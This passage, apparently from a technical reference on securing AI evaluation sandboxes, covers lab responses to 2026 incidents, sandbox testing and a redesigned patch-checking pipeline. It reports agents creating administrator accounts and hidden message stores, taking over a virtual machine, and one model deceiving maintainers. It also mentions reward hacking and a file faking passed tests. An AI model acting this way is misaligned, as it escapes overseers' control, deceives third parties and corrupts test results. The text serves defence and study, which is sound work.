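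An evaluator also has to be able to stop every run at once, and should practise doing so. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its alert. OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, and a system to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

Stopping the agents may not be enough, because what they leave behind can still cause problems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

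A false alarm does less harm if staff can pause a run instead of ending it. When a training job loses its processors, DeepSeek already freezes sandboxes to free memory and later resumes them where they left off. The same method could give staff time to investigate an alarm without losing hours of work.

### What evaluators changed after July 2026

OpenAI made its most drastic changes on July 20, the day it connected its agents to the break-in. It required every job in its research container service to run in a microVM, initially blocked all outbound access, and then removed the package service from that environment. It stopped all training and use of the experimental model five days later.

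OpenAI's longer-term plan gives high-risk code two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. In the July incident, an agent took over its virtual machine, but a separate network control blocked its direct route out, which shows why a second layer is useful. OpenAI lists the two layers under "changes made" but also says it is still implementing the overall design, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is running. Work to isolate or replace other shared services was still under way.

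AISI had fewer changes in place when it published its incident report on August 4. It was building detailed network controls into its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It was also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, a policy change that could start immediately.

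AISI's sandboxing guidelines already recommended matching a sandbox to the evaluation. The July test used virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of them, but the test's network was open. The guidelines treat host and network isolation separately, so an evaluator can follow them carefully on one and still choose poorly on the other.

Anthropic reported on August 31 that its live monitor was running and that it had moved high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger isolation. It had paused training in the riskier environments for several weeks. Most training had since resumed, but some of those environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated monitor. Anthropic had not yet finished controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

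Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices, and it says that external cyber evaluations resumed under them. By default, a sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the key for that service stays outside the sandbox. Before every evaluation, the evaluator has to verify this and confirm that the task is solvable, and then monitor the run live. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told it has no access may conclude that everything it finds is simulated.

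Making tasks solvable is probably among the more demanding of these measures. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to overhaul them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

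### Testing the sandbox itself

Several of these failures began with a protection that people wrongly thought was working. The easiest remedy is to test the protection. SandboxEval, the 51 small tests introduced earlier, does this for ordinary settings. When Rabin and colleagues ran it on the Dyff evaluation framework, every attempt to contact an outside system failed. On a research laptop, they all succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

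The team took care not to cause the damage it was testing for, so some of its results are inferences. For example, it checked whether code had permission to change a file but did not change the file, and it treated blocked network access as a sign that a flood of web requests would fail. The tests are all in Python and cover only Linux. They look for known kinds of weakness, so they can find an exposed key or an open connection, but not an unknown flaw in a hypervisor.

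Looking for unknown flaws in a sandbox takes a capable attacker, and evaluators can now use the model under test as one. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it gets out. This takes far more resources than a fixed set of tests, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. It is still worthwhile because the evaluation itself may give the model hundreds or thousands of chances to find the same hole.

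Both kinds of test need repeating, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly.

### Realism or isolation?

Internet access and disabled safeguards make a capability test more informative and more dangerous. AISI justifies both by saying it has to learn the most a model could do. A human attacker would have the internet, so a model tested without it might seem less capable than it would be when an attacker used it. Filters would hide a model's abilities almost completely, as they did in ExploitGym. If a test understates a model's abilities, the developer may release the model with too little protection, which could harm many more people than the test would.

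This is a strong argument for switching off the filters, but a weaker one for open internet access. AISI's agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, and a local collection could supply most of those. Open access can make a test less accurate, because a model may look up the answer instead of working it out. It also puts at risk people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive.

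AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same settings become more dangerous as models become more capable, so an evaluator has to reassess the risk for every model, even if the test stays the same.

Isolation can also make test results less accurate. A model in a sealed imitation of the internet may detect signs that it is being tested, and some abilities, such as finding information about a real organisation, are hard to measure without real websites.

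The best compromise for most cyber evaluations is probably to disable the filters, seal the sandbox and then restore only the access the task needs. OpenAI's new rules let high-risk jobs use a service that provides cached web content, but allow no other internet access, direct or indirect. Anthropic will consider full access for an outside evaluation of an unreleased model, and works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. This is hard because a monitor would have to recognise a harmful message among ordinary web traffic before the message is sent. Tests that can't meet this condition should use simulated people and websites, even though the results will be harder to interpret.

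### The patch check, redesigned

The patch described at the start of this reference passed through five steps, and its code could cause trouble in most of them. A safer version of the same check might look like this:

| Step | Change | Failure it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything runs | A screening tool without credentials flags edits to dependencies, build files and test settings | A settings file that makes a tool run the author's code, as at CodeRabbit |
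| Fetch dependencies | Known packages come from a saved image. A new package goes into its own sandbox, with no credentials and a read-only package service | A package that steals a key, as happened to the security vendor |
| Build and test | The code runs in a new microVM with no network or credentials, and with limits on time, memory, disk and output | A kernel exploit, an email sent by a test, or an endless loop |
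| Read the results | A grader in another virtual machine compares outputs with answers that the patch never sees | An added file that reports every test as passed, as in SWE-bench |
| Record the verdict | A small service accepts only "pass", "fail" or "unfinished", and only from the grader | Another program writing its own verdict, which Amazon's sandboxes could have allowed |
| Clean up | The checker destroys both virtual machines and keeps the logs elsewhere | Code that waits for the next job, as it could on PyTorch's reused machines |

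These protections add little computing time. Starting two microVMs takes about two seconds from scratch, or 0.14 seconds from snapshots, and even starting from scratch adds only about 0.35% to a ten-minute check. The main burden is the staff time needed to maintain the saved images, review new packages and rewrite tests so that the answers stay outside the environment where the patch runs. Tests of internal functions may still have to run beside the patch, and a person should look more closely at any pass that depends on them.

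A small team that can't do all of this should start by removing credentials and blocking outbound access. These two changes use almost no computing power, and together they would have prevented the worst damage at CodeRabbit and the security vendor.

The new design still can't detect a wrong patch if the tests are too weak, and a flaw in the hypervisor could let code escape. The design also protects only the checker. Once someone merges the patch, its code may run with real data and credentials, and a harmful function that no test triggered could then run for the first time.
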